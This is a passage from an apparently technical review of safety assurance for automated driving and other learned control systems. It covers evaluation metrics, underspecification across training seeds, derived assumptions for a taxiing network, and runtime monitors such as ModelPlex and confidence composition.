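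If the radar instead places the car ahead two metres too close, the errors cancel at 72 km/h and the car stops where it should. The assumption route would record two false assumptions in every emergency, although the system test would show no fault. The test result is correct for the car's present behaviour at that speed. At 108 km/h, the car travels three metres during the delay and stops one metre too far on. If the supplier corrects the radar, the car will stop too far on at both speeds, so improving one component makes the whole system worse.

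### Prediction error and driving performance

Errors also compound over time, because each action changes what the sensors detect next. Research on learned driving models shows how much this matters. Developers often test these models *offline*, by comparing their output with recorded human or expert driving, instead of *online*, by letting them drive. An offline test differs from validating an assumption, but both examine one step while everything around it stays fixed.

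In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 neural networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar simulated town. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between the two was only 0.39 in size, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

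Two of the networks had similar average errors, yet one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of its trips. The network that crashed had made a large, brief steering error in a turn, which had little effect on its average error. Codevilla and colleagues also point out that random errors to both sides make a car wobble around its path, while a steady error to one side ends in a crash. A measure designed to catch steady errors by adding them up over several moments did not predict driving any better.

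Changing the test data helped more. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the data included images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. These side cameras supply views more like those from a car that has drifted off course and has to recover, which a forward camera on an expert's car does not record.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 models on longer and busier simulated routes. They used a driving score that combines the share of a route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Two measures that had correlations of about 0.65 with completed trips in 2018 had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with this score.

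Aich and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors in situations where a model is uncertain. To find these situations, they run the model several times with randomly chosen parts switched off and measure how much its outputs vary. The weighted error reached a correlation of 0.69, which accounts for just under half of the variation between models. But on a remote-controlled car driving longer real routes, the unweighted error predicted the driving score better.

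### Perception metrics that take planning into account

One remedy is to judge a perception error by its effect on the car's plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a metric that runs a planner twice, once with the detected objects and once with the true ones, and measures how much the two plans differ. A falsely detected car that doesn't change the plan barely affects the score. Lay people agreed with this metric significantly more often than with existing ones.

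Agreement with human judgement does not show that the metric predicts accidents. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) identifies the metric's underlying hypothesis, that the change in a planned path directly reflects the consequences for driving.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared metrics of both kinds with how well a simulated car drove. They put each of 16 object detectors into the car, left the planner and everything else unchanged, and let each version drive 36 routes. *Average precision* is the standard measure of detection quality, and the nuScenes Detection Score adds errors in position, size, orientation and speed. The two planner-based measures compare the paths the planner chose when given the detected objects with those it chose when given the true objects.

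| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between planned paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Distance between their end points | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The planner-based metrics did worse than the ordinary ones, especially at predicting collisions. Average precision with more weight on nearby objects predicted collisions best (0.955), but the weighting made it worse at predicting the driving score. Schreier and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on planner-based metrics alone.

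The three decimal places make the ranking look more certain than it is. With 16 detectors, the 95% interval around 0.852 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, and the 16 were eight designs at two stages of training each. All the cars used the same planner. The planner-based measures also differ in detail from the 2020 metric, so the experiment tests the general idea and not that metric.

The correlations are still much higher than those for steering error. One likely reason is that Schreier and colleagues varied only one component and kept the planner fixed. Another is that they calculated the offline scores from the same drives on which they counted collisions, so the test data included the situations that each car's own driving led to. A developer who scores a detector on somebody else's recordings doesn't have this advantage.

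An offline score took about four minutes, while a driving test took three days. A correlation of 0.85 may be good enough for choosing between detectors. It does not give a failure rate, so a detector that ranks first among 16 can still cause too many collisions.

Researchers continue to propose safety-oriented metrics. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors in object and lane detection in one score. On a dataset of simulated accidents, this score finds dangerous errors that conventional metrics miss. To show that such a score predicts how a car drives, researchers would have to compare it with driving results as Schreier and colleagues did.

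### Finding the cause of a failure

A system test can show that something is wrong, but it often doesn't show what. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) studies Alpamayo-1.5, a learned model that plans a car's path from camera images and the car's recent motion, and also generates a written chain of reasoning. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the planned paths hit it.

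Cercola and colleagues distinguish three possible causes, each with a different remedy, and the figure of 58.1% is compatible with all of them. The model might not represent the obstacle at all, the part that generates paths might be unable to produce suitable braking, or the model might represent the obstacle but that information might have too little influence on the path.

Experiments separated the causes. A simple classifier could detect an obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal image data, so the information was present. Feeding the obstacle's exact position into the path generation, without retraining the model, reduced the share of paths that ran into it to 14.5%, so the model was able to plan a stop. But the plan mostly continued the car's previous motion. Removing the record of the car's recent speed changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking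 out the cameras did.

Even the written reasoning had little influence on the planned distance. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways in the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

This is also an argument for system tests, because tests of obstacle recognition alone would have given excellent results even though the car would have hit the obstacles. The choice of test data mattered too. In recorded real drives with a stationary object near the car's path, only 2.5% of the planned paths hit the object, because most of these objects were vehicles parked at the kerb and the car did not need to brake.

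### Reusing evidence after a change

Evidence about assumptions can remain valid when the software changes. In the worked case, the engineers used 192,000 hours of driving to establish how often an assumption breaks on certain roads. If the manufacturer changes only the rule that decides when to brake, and the new rule relies on the same assumption, that frequency still holds. The engineers must verify the new software and repeat the 9,400 staged breaks to measure the new share. With a system test alone, they would strictly need another 4.8 million hours.

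How much developers can reuse depends on what they measured. A rate of radar misreadings no longer applies when the radar is replaced. Planner-based metrics have a similar limitation because they require a trained planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) points out that a planner trained with perfect object data may react differently from the one in a practical system. A developer who replaces the planner therefore has to recalculate the scores, even if the detector is the same. Average precision does not depend on the planner, so it needs no recalculation, but it also does not reflect a new planner's greater sensitivity to certain errors.

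### Smaller test suites

Testing parts separately can also reduce the number of tests. Suppose a braking system's behaviour depends on the position of the sun (10 values), the reflectivity of the vehicle ahead (8), speed (5) and road grip (3). Testing every combination takes 10 × 8 × 5 × 3 = 1,200 tests. If perception depends only on the first three factors and braking only on speed and grip, testing them separately takes 400 + 15 = 415 tests.

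The saving depends on how thorough the tests have to be. To cover every pair of values, a suite needs at least as many tests as the product of the two largest value counts, here 10 × 8 = 80. The separate suites would need 80 + 15 = 95, so splitting the system increases the total.

In 2019, researchers estimated the effect for an automated motorway driving system in nine scenarios. They divided the driving task into layers, such as detecting objects, predicting their movement, and planning and carrying out the manoeuvre, and calculated how many tests each approach would require.

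| Combinations the tests must cover | Tests of the whole system | Separate tests of the layers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three factors | 6.8 million | 50,000 | About 130 times |
| Any ten factors | 670 trillion | 31 trillion | About 20 times |

Part of the reduction comes from each layer depending on fewer factors, as in the small example. The researchers also let similar scenarios share perception tests, which saves tests when the required coverage is low. Finally, they assumed that a simpler part needs less thorough coverage than the whole, because fewer factors have to coincide to make it fail. They had no data from automated driving to support this assumption. By their figures, the assumption contributes a factor of about 10, so without it the reduction in the second row would be closer to a factor of two.

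At one simulated test per second, a single computer would finish the 50,000 tests needed to cover any three factors in 14 hours. The 31 trillion tests would still occupy 10,000 computers for almost a century. Nobody knows yet how many factors must coincide to cause the failures that matter in automated driving. In the error reports from other fields that the researchers used as a guide, the number was never higher than six.

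The calculation counts tests, not the failures they find. The researchers acknowledge that no one has yet shown that testing the layers separately can fully replace testing the complete system. The radar and the slow brakes illustrate the difficulty, since each would pass a separate test that allowed it the full three-metre margin.

### When one approach is enough

The assumption route is enough by itself if the list of assumptions is complete, the engineers have verified the software and the way its errors combine, and the resulting limit is below the accepted rate. The last condition is the easiest to check. If people accepted one false braking in 500 hours, the worked case's limit of one in 1,000 hours would be low enough, and nobody would need to know how many broken assumptions cause braking. A complete list is plausible for antilock brakes but much harder to defend for a system that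 has to recognise whatever may lie on a road.

A system test is sufficient if the accepted failure rate is high enough to measure, the test conditions match those of use, and someone can reliably tell when the system has acted wrongly. Suppose a parking aid is allowed to stop needlessly once in 100 hours. By the zero-failure bound, 300 representative hours without a needless stop are enough. The engineers can repeat such a test in every new city and after every software update, so they lose little by having no separate evidence about the assumptions. An emergency brake that is allowed to stop the car needlessly only once in 10 million hours would need 30 million hours of testing each time.

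## What changes when the assumptions are learned from data?

A designer who assumes that only vehicles reflect like vehicles can write this down before anyone builds the brake, and a colleague can then look for counterexamples, such as cans. When a system learns from examples to recognise vehicles, nobody writes the assumption down. It forms during training, as a pattern in what may be millions of numerical weights.

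Spanfelner and colleagues call a deduction model *underspecified* if engineers know that a relation exists for all cases but have only samples of it. For example, nobody can describe every object that might appear on a road, so developers choose some distinguishing features, collect correctly classified examples, and use a method such as machine learning to extend the classification to everything else. This does not establish that the extended classification is correct.

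The order of events also changes. The airbag designers had a simplified model of an accident before they began, so they could estimate in advance how much the simplification mattered. With an underspecified model, developers choose a general type of function, write much of the software, and then adjust the function's parameters to fit the samples. Because the deduction model is complete only at the end, Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge its effects beforehand, even in theory.

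### Samples in place of a specification

Until training is finished, the samples are the only specification of what the system should recognise. A video system might have thousands of hours of classified driving footage, but this covers a tiny part of all possible situations, and no document gives the right answer for the rest. For the software developers, any program that handles the samples correctly is correct, even if it violates the safety goal in use.

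This makes ordinary verification much less informative. Rules on code coverage require developers to test every part of a neural network's software, including each untrained neuron. Spanfelner and colleagues accept that someone has to show that "neurons behave like neurons", but this doesn't show whether the trained combination has captured the relevant relations in the world. In terms of W, S and R, the tests confirm that the software meets a specification S that would serve equally well for recognising cars or cats, because everything specific to the safety goal enters later, through the data.

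Their illustration is a straight line fitted to samples of a sine curve. The line fits the samples well, but no choice of slope and height will make it follow the whole curve. As an invented example, suppose every sample of y = sin x has an x between −0.5 and 0.5. The line y = 0.975x then passes within 0.01 of all of them, but at x = 3 it gives 2.9, while the true value is 0.14. Testing the line on fresh samples from the same range would not reveal this error, however many were used.

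A large neural network can represent both a line and a sine, so the model is no longer restricted to one type of function. But both fit the samples from the narrow range almost equally well, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than the samples.

### Networks that score alike and behave differently

The network that training produces can depend on something as arbitrary as the *random seed*, a number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting weights. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can return many different networks with equally good test scores. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, 50 times on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the seed. They then tested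 all 50 networks on ordinary and heavily degraded photographs.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

The drop in average accuracy affects all 50 networks and is a familiar weakness. The spread in accuracy between networks is the evidence for underspecification, and it is about 24 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the degraded ones. Larger networks first trained on a much bigger collection were more accurate throughout, but their spread still grew from 0.1 points on ordinary images to 1.9 on images with altered contrast.

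The same paper includes a medical case closer to actual use. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed for the last phase of training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that sample size alone did not explain it. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get a better or worse network depending on an arbitrary choice of seed.

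D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data contain a misleading pattern. One skin-cancer network relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so any network trained to do well on those images would tend to use them, whatever its seed. Developers have to change the data to fix that. With underspecification, a sound network may already be among the candidates, but developers cannot identify it with the usual test.

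The effect also appears in more recent work on formal proofs. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, stopping each once it reached 99.4% accuracy. For 100 images per network, they used a verification program to try to prove that changing each pixel by up to a fixed amount could not alter the network's answer. Across the ten networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The share of images for which the proof succeeded averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

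That figure is the most dramatic one they report. The standard deviation was 22.3 points at slightly smaller pixel changes and 20.5 at slightly larger ones, and it was between about 5 and 12 points for networks that detect frost in images of Mars. The program also had only five minutes per image, so a missing proof may mean that it ran out of time. The proofs show that a network's answer is consistent, not that it is correct, so a network passes even if it mistakes a can for a car, as long as it still does so after every small change to the image.

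To test whether a developer could train ten networks and keep the best, Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves. For digits, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.311, which with only ten networks is compatible with no relation.

Evidence about one trained network therefore does not automatically apply to its successor, even if the architecture, data and test score are the same. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between random seeds also increases the evidence developers need to claim that one medical-imaging model outperforms another.

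### From a gap in the data to a failure

Engineers can ask how a bad assumption would lead to harm even if nobody can read the assumptions directly. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) divides the path into stages. A cause, such as a limitation of the training data, produces an insufficiency in the trained model. A *triggering condition*, meaning a particular kind of input, turns the insufficiency into a wrong output, which becomes a safety-related failure if later processing does not catch it.

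A pedestrian detector might generalise poorly to wheelchair users because its training images contain very few of them. This has no consequences until a wheelchair user crosses the road. If the detector then reports an empty road and no other check contradicts it, the car drives on. In his own analysis of a pedestrian detector, Burton lists underspecification as a cause of poor generalisation. He proposes balancing the training set and, for missed pedestrians, comparing the detector's output with other sensors during the drive.

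He states the requirement on the learned component as a contract. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

where M(i) is the component's output, A(i) says that the input satisfies the stated assumptions about the operating conditions and the rest of the system, and G is a guarantee that may tolerate limited errors. Since nobody can prove this for every input, he replaces it with a minimum probability that G holds when A does.

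Burton's A contains more situations than the set A used so far, because it requires only the stated assumptions to hold, rather than *all* assumptions. The assumptions a network learns in training are not stated, so the guarantee can fail even when every stated assumption is true. Burton also leaves open how engineers should show that the stated assumptions are valid and stay valid, which is the older part of the problem.

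Burton sorts the evidence for such a contract into four kinds: direct measurement of the failure rate, tests for particular weaknesses, measures that catch errors in operation, and measures taken during design. He expects that no single kind will usually be enough, because a black-box failure rate depends on how often the triggering conditions occur, and nobody knows that frequency exactly.

He also wants engineers to assess protective measures separately for each class of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 100 pedestrians in a test, 80 because parked cars partly hide them and 20 because their clothes blend into the background. A comparison with radar catches 10% of the partly hidden pedestrians and 90% of the camouflaged ones, which leaves 72 + 2 = 74 misses. An engineer who had tested the radar check only on camouflaged pedestrians and applied the 90% to all 100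 would have expected 10 misses.

More recent work adds probabilities to causal structures of this kind using *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which arrows connect causes to effects and the probability of each effect depends on its causes. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) derives the arrows from fault trees, which trace a hazard back to the events that could produce it, and includes the suitability of the data and the coverage of the tests as variables. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) places failures of learned components within a broader causal analysis of the system's safety. Such a diagram makes an engineer's reasoning easier to challenge, but somebody must still supply the probabilities, and it is hard to see how anyone could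 reliably estimate how much a more balanced training set helps.

### Deriving the assumption from the rest of the system

Another approach is to work out what the rest of the system needs from the learned component. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

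The analysis leaves out the camera and the network.

1. The engineers model the controller and the movement of the aircraft, and check that the system is safe if every estimate is right. It is.
2. They then let the estimates take any value at all, however wrong, and find the sequences that lead to a violation.
3. Working backwards from the violations, they exclude every estimate after which the aircraft could no longer be sure of staying safe.

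The modelled system is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy the remaining condition, called the *weakest assumption*. Nobody has to guess which properties of the network matter.

The coarsest version divides both position and heading into three zones. If the aircraft is far to the right and pointing further right, only a left turn keeps it safe, because going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning right takes its heading past 35 degrees. Three of the nine possible reports make the controller turn left, so the derived assumption allows only those three.

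Păsăreanu and colleagues also used 11,108 images to measure how often the network confuses the zones. We can use their error rates to calculate how the network would do in this position if errors in position and heading are independent, as their model assumes.

| The network's report | Command | Result in the model | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far right, pointing right (the truth) | Turn left | Safe | 31.1% |
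| Far right, pointing straight | Turn left | Safe | 22.7% |
| Near the centre, pointing right | Turn left | Safe | 20.5% |
| Anything else | Go straight or turn right | Violation | 25.7% |

The network's report is exactly right less than a third of the time, but it is good enough about three-quarters of the time. Accuracy alone would make the network look much worse for this purpose than it is. The network would still be unacceptable, because about one report in four leads to an immediate violation. The calculation does not cover how often the aircraft gets into this position.

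A developer can use a condition like this as a test criterion, or in training, where it is less demanding than requiring the exact answer. The condition is also short. In a stricter version that refers only to the network's reports, the whole assumption has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With the finest grid, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and a laptop computed the assumption in 82 seconds.

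The stricter version exists because a taxiing aircraft does not know its true position, so only the reports can be checked during operation. But it also forbids some sequences that would have been harmless. Over a long enough run, the probability that the network violates the stricter version approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

The proof covers the controller and a simplified model of how an aircraft moves. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, given the network's size and the variety of outside conditions. Engineers still have to use data to check whether they satisfy it, but they now know which assumption to test.

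### Driving systems trained end to end

The taxiing analysis depends on an interface where the network passes two quantities with a known meaning to a hand-written controller. A driving system trained *end to end* learns the whole path from sensor data to driving, and may have no such interface for engineers to make assumptions about.

In *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) describe Tesla's approach as end-to-end learning from camera data, organised around a cycle called the *data engine*. A new network first runs in customers' cars without controlling them. More than 200 triggers pick out moments when it seems to be wrong, for example because its estimates of another vehicle's position or speed are inconsistent. Tesla labels these moments, adds them to the training data and to a set of regression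 tests, and retrains the network.

The data engine collects samples where the existing ones have proved inadequate, which is a sensible response to underspecification. But a trigger fires only if there is some sign of an error, and a network that consistently mistakes a can for a car may give none. Silent running is also an offline test in the sense used earlier, because the network's mistakes do not change what the camera records next. Ullrich and colleagues note that moving from silent running to controlling the car requires a safety argument, and that Tesla had not published one.

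#### What engineers can recover

Developers can have an end-to-end system produce intermediate outputs, such as a list of detected objects or a written explanation, and treat these as a substitute for the missing interface. But these outputs may not reflect how the system drives. The driving model Alpamayo-1.5, for example, registered obstacles in simulated scenes but planned most of its paths into them. An intermediate output can show that the system has the information, but to learn whether the driving depends on it, someone has to change the information and see whether the path changes.

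Targeted tests can reveal false assumptions without inspecting the network's internals. D'Amour and colleagues describe *contrastive* tests, which alter one feature of an input and check whether the output changes as it should. A tester could take a recorded scene with a can in the lane and replace only the can with a stopped car. If the system plans to brake for both or for neither, the tester has found a false assumption. Other tests compare performance between subgroups, such as day and night, or measure it in conditions outside the training data.

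Each test recovers one assumption, and only for the scenes it covers. The tester also has to think of what to test, such as how the network responds to cans. If the network has learned to brake wherever the road surface changes colour, a thousand scenes with cans on uniform asphalt will not reveal it.

#### The case for testing the whole system

This makes the case for whole-system evidence stronger than it is for conventional software. Any list of assumptions reconstructed from outside will have gaps, but people can count needless stops without such a list. They can still say what the car must not do, even if they cannot say how the network decides. Whole-system evidence seems better for outcomes that occur often enough to count, such as injury crashes in a large fleet.

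However, retraining weakens the claim. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for one hour a day, would need 300 days to cover the 30 million hours that the zero-failure bound requires for the emergency brake. A manufacturer that retrains the network every month would replace it long before that, and the experiments with random seeds are a reason not to assume that the new network behaves like the old one. A million cars would cover the hours in 30 days, but if the network is in control during that time, customers would be the ones testing it.

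### Learned world models

A *world model* predicts how a system's surroundings will change, including in response to the system's actions. Programmers write this model by hand in a conventional simulator, but it can also be learned from recordings and then used to generate video of traffic that never took place. Ullrich and colleagues discuss work on video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which could reduce the need for recorded drives and widen the range of test scenarios but did not yet reliably reproduce physics or cause and effect.

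A braking test depends on the simulator getting cause and effect right. Recorded drivers almost always brake for a stationary car, so the recordings contain few examples of what happens when they don't. A world model trained on them might let the obstacle drift aside or fade away, and the simulated car would pass the test even if it never braked. The world model is itself an underspecified deduction model, since many versions of it could predict ordinary traffic equally well but disagree about emergencies. If developers train the driver and the simulator on the same recordings, both may have the same gap, which no amount of simulated driving will expose.

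#### World models as a basis for proof

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed using world models for proofs, in an approach called *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The argument has the same form as W ∧ S ⇒ R, with the world model as W. The obvious objection is that the proof is only as reliable as the world model, which itself needs validation.

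The taxiing system shows how large the effect can be, although its model is tiny and only partly learned. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) combined TaxiNet's measured error rates with models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line. An earlier analysis had used a single set of error rates for all images. Watson and colleagues separated bright images from dark ones and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

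They then calculated the worst case for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead. It taxis for two stretches of 20 time steps each.

| Light in the two stretches | Highest probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

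The pooled figure follows correctly from its model, but the model assumes that the light is drawn at random at every step, which is not how real light behaves. As a result, the figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and little more than half the true figure for one that taxis in the dark, and checking the proof would not reveal either error.

One reply is to make the world model cautious. If nobody knows what the light will be, engineers can take the worst of the four sequences and promise no more than 55.1%. Watson and colleagues also give a rule for journeys of any length. If the risk in one stretch is at most ε, whatever the light, and each stretch leaves the aircraft in a condition from which the same limit applies again, the risk over k stretches is at most

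1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

If the risk on each stretch is at most 1%, the risk over ten stretches is at most 9.6%, whatever the order of bright and dark stretches. Such limits are often higher than the true risk, so engineers who rely on them may reject a usable system. The guarantee covers only the conditions on the list, which Watson and colleagues assume an expert can supply. For example, it does not cover glare on a wet taxiway if the images don't include it.

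Engineers can also leave out the part of the world that is hardest to model, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did when they allowed the network to produce any output. Their proof requires a model of only the controller and the moving aircraft, not light or cameras. But someone must then show by other means that the network meets the derived assumption.

Another argument for explicit world models, probably the best one, is that people can compare a separate model's predictions with recordings, and several systems can share the effort of checking it. The assumptions inside an end-to-end network can't be checked this way. How much this helps depends on what is being modelled. An aircraft's movement on a taxiway follows well-understood physics, and a few weeks of measurements might settle whether a model of it is good enough. But a world model for city traffic has to predict what other people will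 do, which Spanfelner and colleagues thought nobody could ever do completely.

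## How are assumptions checked while the system is in use?

Engineers check assumptions during operation with *monitors*, which compare each assumption with the conditions the system encounters. Validation before release cannot replace them, because the system's surroundings keep changing and engineers may have missed some assumptions. For example, the designers of the radar brake may have assumed without realizing it that the sensor sits level, which is no longer true when an owner's heavy luggage tilts the car.

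Poddey and colleagues think it is impossible to prove the assumptions behind a complex system in an open environment. They therefore want the system's makers to keep checking these assumptions, and the safety argument built on them, after release. They call this *ongoing validation*.

### Assumption monitors

A monitor can't catch a model's mistakes if it has the same limitations. For example, a monitor that relied on the radar brake's own classifier would never raise an alarm about a misread can. Poddey and colleagues therefore want monitors to be "intentionally extrinsic" to the model, so that the same limitations don't affect both.

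One such check could use the car's path. If the radar reports a stationary vehicle in the lane and the car then drives over that spot without a collision, there was no vehicle. This check works even if no one anticipated that cans could cause false reports.

Monitoring could also give an early warning. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a million cars misread 200,000 cans a year but made only 1,000 needless stops, because most misreadings ended too early or happened at a harmless speed. The monitor would record the mistake whenever a car then ran over the can, which could mean hundreds of reports a day across the fleet. Poddey and colleagues call each such event an *incident* and expect good monitoring to reveal many false assumptions before anyone is harmed.

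They distinguish two responses to an alarm. *Recovery* restores normal operation, for example by heating a radar sensor covered in snow. *Degradation* reduces what the system does to prevent serious harm. An automated car might slow down or come to a safe stop, and an emergency brake might switch itself off and notify the driver.

Poddey and colleagues add a second safeguard in case a false assumption goes unnoticed. Engineers derive constraints on the system's behaviour from the losses they must prevent, and monitor these constraints too. A constraint on the radar brake might allow only mild braking while another car is close behind, unless a camera confirms the obstacle. This would prevent some rear-end collisions even if the assumption about reflections were false.

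Each monitor relies on its own assumptions. For example, the constraint just described works only if the rear sensor detects the car behind. In Poddey and colleagues' procedure, engineers add these assumptions to the list, check the whole design against the longer list, and repeat until they find no new ones.

### ModelPlex

Engineers can check assumptions about physical motion with a monitor derived from a safety proof. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer presented a method for this, ModelPlex, in 2014. Engineers first model the controller and the motion it controls, and prove that the modelled system is safe. The proof does not cover a real car that moves differently from the model, so ModelPlex derives a formula that compares successive measurements and is true only if the model allows the change from one to the next. As long as the formula remains true, the proof applies to the observed motion.

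A simplified example shows how this works. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at distance d and speed v. The model assumes that the brakes slow the car by at least b = 5 metres per second squared, and the controller makes a new decision every T = 0.5 seconds. It may hold the speed only if

d ≥ v²/(2b) + vT,

and must otherwise brake. The first term is the stopping distance and the second is how far the car travels before the next decision. If the condition holds now, the car will still have room to stop half a second later, and the safety proof repeats this step for every decision. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car needs 40 + 10 = 50 metres.

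One monitor checks the controller's commands before the car carries them out. If the controller commands the car to hold its speed 45 metres from the obstacle, the monitor rejects the command and applies the brakes. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so this is early enough. The controller could be an unverified neural network, because the monitor checks only its commands.

Another monitor checks the car's motion. If the car starts braking at 20 metres per second, its speed half a second later should be at most 17.5. If the sensors measure 18.5, the car is slowing at only 3 metres per second squared, perhaps because the road is wet. The software and the brakes may both be working as specified, but the assumption about braking is false and the proof no longer applies.

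Measurements contain errors, so a practical monitor needs some tolerance. If it accepts speeds up to 0.4 metres per second above the prediction, it will miss brakes that achieve only 4.2 metres per second squared. With those brakes, the car needs almost 48 metres to stop instead of 40. Waiting for a second measurement would let the monitor detect smaller shortfalls in braking, but it would also delay the alarm. In 2018 Mitsch and Platzer extended their approach to systems in which sensors cannot observe every variable directly.

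### Combining confidence in several assumptions

When observations are uncertain, a monitor can report the probability that an assumption holds instead of a yes or no. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a three-step method for combining several such probabilities into one.

1. Engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions and write down which combination of them is sufficient for safety. A system might need all of them, or only one of two if it has a spare sensor.
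2. They build a monitor for each assumption. Its output, the *confidence*, estimates the probability that the assumption holds. They then calibrate it on recorded data, so that an assumption with a confidence of 80% holds in about 80% of such cases.
3. They combine the confidences with a function that suits the logical formula from the first step.

Suppose safety requires two assumptions to hold, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. If these confidences are right and the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is the product, 0.72. Even if the assumptions are dependent, the probability lies between 0.7 and 0.8, so the product is a close estimate here. With two confidences of 0.5, the range would be 0 to 0.5.

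Averaging gives 0.85, which is too high because two assumptions cannot both hold more often than the less certain one does. Squaring the product is more cautious and gives 0.52.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested these functions on two simulated systems, both steered by neural networks. The first was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must gather speed on one slope of a valley to climb the other. It counted as safe if it reached the top within 110 steps. One assumption concerned its starting position and sensor errors, and the other was that its motion fit a model with the gentler of two possible slopes. The second system was an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. A fin got stuck in about a third of its runs, which violated the assumption about its motion.

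The table shows how well each method predicted whether the system would be safe. The calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the actual share of safe outcomes. The ranking score is the probability that a safe case receives higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Mountain car: calibration error | Mountain car: ranking score | Underwater vehicle: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking score |
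|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.807 |
| Squared product | 0.213 | 0.784 | 0.239 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.917 |

Every combination ranked the cases better than either monitor alone, but not all were better calibrated. The Bayesian estimate had the best ranking score for the underwater vehicle and the worst calibration for the mountain car. Both the Bayesian estimate and logistic regression require recordings of the two monitors working together. The product did about as well as logistic regression and doesn't require these recordings, so separate teams can develop and calibrate their monitors.

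Even the better calibration errors, around 0.1, are far too large to demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10 million hours. The product's ranking score of 0.784 for the mountain car means it puts more than one in five pairs of safe and unsafe cases in the wrong order.

Overconfidence is worse for safety than underconfidence, so Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors to penalize it more heavily. For the underwater vehicle, the product's worst overestimate fell from 0.18 to zero, but its average calibration error rose from 0.107 to 0.31 because it was now much too pessimistic. For the mountain car, the worst overestimate barely changed. The second monitor had become more cautious on average, but less so when its confidence was above 90%, when an operator would be most inclined to trust it. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than for the final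 decision on safety.

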